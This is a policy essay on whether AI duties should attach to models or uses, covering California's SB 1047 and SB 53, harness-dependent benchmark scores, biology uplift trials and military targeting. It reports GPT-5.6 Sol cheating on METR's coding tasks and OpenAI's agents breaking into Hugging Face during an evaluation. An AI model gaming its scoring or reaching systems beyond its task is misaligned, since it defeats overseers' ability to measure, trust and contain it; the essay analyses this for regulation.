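His other main reason was that the bill took no account of how a system was used, including whether it worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. It would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This reason counts against attaching legal duties to models, even if a legislature identifies the dangerous models well.

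Newsom's two reasons are hard to reconcile. If a governor worries about a small biology model before anyone has deployed it, he is worrying about what the model can do. Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom wanted a future bill to cover only AI in high-risk environments that makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. In his message, he criticises SB 1047 for ignoring these factors, but he does not explicitly ask for a law limited to them.

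Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has no such limit. The law covers companies that use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model (Tjan, 2025, *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*). These companies must publish how they have tested their models for dangerous capabilities, according to the United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney.

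*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) describes the law as a response to an expert report that Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, and mentions Congress's failure to pass a comprehensive AI law. By signing SB 53, Newsom accepted a duty triggered by training compute, whatever the model's eventual use. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, whereas SB 1047 would have required safeguards, so the burden on developers may have mattered to him at least as much as the trigger.

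### Testing as early warning

Tests of models can still be useful even though context matters. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use. Which works best depends on the capability. *Deep Ignorance* made models worse at some dangerous biology by leaving it out of their training data, but a developer cannot remove the ability to write a convincing email this way.

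Narayanan and Kapoor also want testing to continue, but with a different aim. In red teaming, people deliberately try to get harmful results from a model. They argue that because any model can be misused, red teams should look for what attackers can do that they couldn't do before. Their example is a system that gathers personal details from social media, writes a phishing email, takes over an account, steals data and hides the traces. Defenders would need to know about such a system early. Claude Mythos Preview's completion of AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company was this kind of warning.

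Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have outsiders lead these tests. If a developer finds its model giving forbidden answers, it can retrain the model and avoid bad publicity. But if it finds that the model helps hackers in ways it cannot prevent, it must either withhold the model or admit that it is knowingly selling a hacking tool, so it has a reason not to look very hard for such uses. This is an argument for requiring tests before release, which SB 53 only partly does because the developer tests its own model.

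Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to accidents. The break-in at Hugging Face was closer to an accident, since no malicious user asked OpenAI's agents to attack the company. A law that regulates AI by its use might have classified the evaluation as research or testing, which legislators often exempt. Context still mattered, because agents without internet access could not have reached Hugging Face. But to judge how strictly to isolate the agents, OpenAI needed some idea of what they could do.

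### Two scores on one day

Another objection is that capabilities matter but cannot be measured in the abstract. A tester has to choose the tasks, the tools, the time limit and a rule for counting success, and the same weights get a different score when those choices change.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a clear example. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes the benchmark as a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The model has to explore each game, infer its rules and goal, and plan its moves. Software called a harness passes the state of the game to the model and sends back the model's actions.

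On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness and 99.9 per cent in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to what each harness retains. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. The higher score cost about $19,000 to obtain, compared with $26,000 for the lower one.

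The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the second harness with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also corrected its earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The older model had played in the standard harness, so the gap reflected both a better model and better software.

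The effect is not limited to Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels with the two settings enabled.

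ARC-AGI-3 does not test dangerous skills, but like a long cyberattack, it requires an agent to remember what it has already tried. If a law imposed duties on any model that scored above 80 per cent on such a test, it would cover Astra in one harness but not in the other.

### What to do with a model that cheats

The scoring rule can matter even more than the harness. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR gave it more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. R&D World gives three estimates of the time horizon, which differ only in how METR treated the cheating.

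| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The upper end of the interval is about five and a half years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

A simple model helps to explain how one scoring decision can have such a large effect. Suppose the odds of success on a task that takes a person t hours are

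odds = (h / t)^k

Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which the odds of success are even, and k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a model completes 80 per cent of 4-hour tasks (odds of 4) and 50 per cent of 16-hour tasks (odds of 1), then h is 16 hours and k is 1. If the tester counts some cheating as success, and the result on the 16-hour tasks rises to 67 per cent (odds of 2), the horizon becomes 64 hours. At 75 per cent, it would be about 3,200 hours. Once the model does well on the longest tasks available, the tester is extrapolating, and a few disputed results can change the estimate greatly. Discarding these results does not solve the problem, because METR then loses data from some of its most informative tasks.

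How to count a cheat depends on why someone wants the score. A company that plans to sell the model's programming services should count it as a failure, since the customer would not get working software. A security assessor might be most interested in the cheats themselves, because a model that finds and exploits a weakness in its scoring program has shown a skill that could also help it get round other restrictions.

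(METR's account also passed through the developer. Because METR had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before publication.)

### From test scores to a laboratory

Even a reliable score may not predict what a person can do with a model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a physical laboratory between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and leading AI models, and the other 76 people had the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that might have blocked some answers.

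The participants worked alone for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. Their tasks represented the main steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus. To succeed on the main measure, a participant had to complete cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants struggled to get accurate help with cloning, where the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

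Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, got a very different result with models of the same generation. Their novices answered biology problems at a computer, some of them for up to 13 hours, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. On three of the four tests for which the researchers had experts' scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. But models working alone often beat the novices they were helping, so an assessor who looked only at the models' own scores would have overestimated what these users achieved. The computer tests also didn't require manual skill or healthy cells.

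The laboratory trial does not rule out that AI helps novices. Only nine people completed the main sequence, and two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a small hindrance or a considerable help.

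The models are also old, and their successors may give better advice about cloning. Novices may also have learned to ask better questions. On the other hand, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and it did not require participants to join the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

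### Testing without knowing the customer

An assessor needs some use in mind to choose tasks and a scoring rule, but that use can be imagined. OpenAI, for example, designed its test of gpt-oss around a hypothetical attacker.

Results that depend on the set-up are also still informative, provided the assessor treats them as a minimum. If S is the collection of set-ups an assessor has tried, then

capability ≥ the best score in S

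A model that fails a task in ten harnesses may still succeed in an eleventh, and one success proves that the weights can do the task with that equipment. For Astra, 99.9 per cent is therefore the better estimate of what the model can do in these games, while 62.7 per cent is better for comparing it with other models in the standard harness. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's first estimate approximates what the model achieves within the rules, but how much more it could do is unknown.

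So a test can establish a danger more firmly than it can rule one out. This is a problem for any law that requires testing, because a developer that wants a low score can use a poor harness and stop early. The law would have to specify how much effort the tester must make, and perhaps let someone else repeat the test with a better harness.

Laboratory trials instead measure how much a particular kind of person gains from the model. An assessor needs both kinds of evidence. If a model fails the computer tests under strong elicitation, an expensive trial with novices may be unnecessary. If it passes, the trial can show how much of its skill people can use when they cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. An expert who can tell the difference might gain more from the model or might need it less, and Hong and colleagues' results cannot show which.

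### Dangers that the usual tests leave out

Khlaaf and colleagues object that policymakers have concentrated on whether AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and have neglected how armed forces already use it for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). ISTAR systems collect information about people and places and help commanders decide whom or what to attack.

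Khlaaf and colleagues cite as precedents Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, decision systems that the Israeli military used in Gaza. They write that these systems relied on faulty personal data and that their use contributed to a significant civilian death toll. None of the three is a general-purpose model, but companies have proposed using such models for similar work. The defence contractor Primer Technologies has advertised a platform that writes targeting reports from publicly available information. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that this information is full of errors and deliberate deception.

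People who test models for dangerous capabilities usually assume that a more skilful model is more dangerous. In military targeting, a model may be dangerous because it is bad at the task, and improving it may not reduce the harm. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations a month and 10 per cent are wrong, which gives 100 errors. Its successor is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, so commanders trust it more and ask for 4,000 recommendations, which gives 200 errors. To judge the danger, an assessor would need to know how commanders use the model, how much time they have to check its work, and what happens after a mistake.

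The problem of personal data begins earlier, when developers train commercial models on information about real people that could help an enemy identify and track them. Khlaaf and colleagues cite a case in which someone connected smart glasses to a face-recognition service and a language model to infer strangers' names, jobs and other details. They add that attackers can extract some training data just by questioning a model, so keeping the weights secret gives only partial protection. Unlearning can make matters worse, because research they cite found that attackers could use the change in a model to reconstruct the data that unlearning was meant to remove.

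They therefore want developers to keep personal data out of training, and armed forces to trace the data and human labour behind any model they use. They also want states to investigate whether military-only models would be safer, though they doubt that separation would fix the errors or prevent data extraction. A ban on personal data in training would apply before anyone knew the model's purpose, so that proposal supports early duties on developers.

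Evidence since 2024 is mixed on their claim that weapons of mass destruction distract from present dangers. Hong and colleagues' results give some reason for caution about claims of biological danger, at least for novices using the models of 2025. But Mythos Preview and Astra have since found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which shows that attention to such capabilities was justified, even if surveillance deserved more attention.

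OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was not written to cover conventional military skills. The tests of gpt-oss and Mythos 5.1 also covered other dangers, so they would not show how well a model chooses targets or how often it mistakes one person for another. Companies with Pentagon contracts may test for this privately, but the public cannot rely on tests it has not seen.

Hickey, then at OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that evaluations of military models were not widespread and called on researchers to develop them. EdgeRunner AI's later question sets are one example, but they measure how useful a model is to soldiers, so a high score is good for the army that owns the model. Testing for danger would also require identifying who might be harmed by the same ability or by its failures.

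A developer can worry about a danger that its tests don't cover. Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon two uses, mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, and both are close to those that Khlaaf and colleagues describe.

### Telling a military model from a civilian one

To add military skills to the list of tests, someone would have to decide which skills are military. Military strategy, for example, calls for long-term planning and awareness of what other parties might do, but so does a company's decision about whether to enter a new market. Hickey's "GPT dilemma" is that general-purpose models that raise civilian productivity also strengthen armed forces, so states will want them everywhere and will struggle to read one another's intentions.

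Hickey looks for signs of military purpose at each stage of development. Computing chips and pretraining data reveal little, because a climate laboratory and a weapons designer can use much the same ones. Fine-tuning data reveal more, because a developer chooses them for a narrower task, and weapons hardware reveals the most. The American Aegis system could defend against short- and medium-range missiles but not longer-range ones, so deploying it could signal a limited, defensive aim. By contrast, a general model that predicts the path of a medium-range missile may also work for a long-range one.

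Hickey also proposes a way to think about how much civilian progress adds to military strength. If an x per cent improvement in civilian capability leads to a y per cent improvement in military capability, the spillover is y/x. When this ratio is close to 1, outsiders can hardly separate civilian development from military development. He judged the ratio low in 2024 because armed forces had barely adopted these models. That evidence is out of date now that the Pentagon has cleared eight companies' technology for its classified networks, although wider adoption alone does not show how much stronger the models have made the US military.

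The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty worked for years partly because inspectors could count missiles and check their serial numbers. Models are harder to verify because an army can replace a weapon's software after the inspectors leave. Hickey suggests that states could instead test one another's models under agreed conditions, beginning with allies. These tests would show what a model can do but not what its owner intends, and a state might still withhold results showing, for instance, that its model could detect a mobile nuclear launcher.

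### What each objection counts against

The objections have different implications for the strong conclusion (that all duties attach to the model), the modest one (that somebody must test the model before anyone knows its purpose) and the military exemption.

| Objection | Strong conclusion | Modest conclusion | Military exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety depends on context | Defeats it | Leaves it standing, with early warning as the aim | Counts against it, unless other rules govern military uses |
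| Measurement needs a use | Makes fixed thresholds unreliable | Limits what a good result can prove | Has little direct bearing |
| The tests omit military dangers | Counts against relying on tests of the model alone | Calls for more kinds of test | Counts strongly against it |

Danger does not lie in the model alone, because the same model needs different precautions for different uses. An error rate that is acceptable for summarising old reports may be intolerable for choosing military targets. However well a model scores, commanders still need rules about what they must check and when they must stop.

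The modest conclusion is most vulnerable to the objection that dangerous capabilities are hard to measure. If assessors could not tell dangerous models from harmless ones, a duty to test would serve no purpose. The evidence suggests they sometimes can. Scores vary with the harness and scoring rules, but a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the test. A reassuring result is weaker evidence, especially about what someone with better tools than the assessor's could do with the model.

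Critics who want to regulate uses have the most trouble justifying the military exemption. Newsom criticized SB 1047 for ignoring high-risk environments, critical decisions and sensitive data. A system that recommends which people to attack involves all three. By that standard, it should be among the first systems a law covers, but a military exemption excludes it. Supporters of use-based regulation can accept the exemption only if another authority controls the same uses at least as carefully. Weapons reviews provide some of that control, but a model that only compiles files on people for intelligence officers may never count as a weapon.

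The difficulty of telling models apart, which Hickey describes, also limits how far an exemption can reasonably extend. Legislators can exempt an army's targeting system because its purpose is reasonably clear. To exempt military models as well, they would need a property that distinguishes those models from civilian ones, and a model on sale to both hospitals and armies has no such property.
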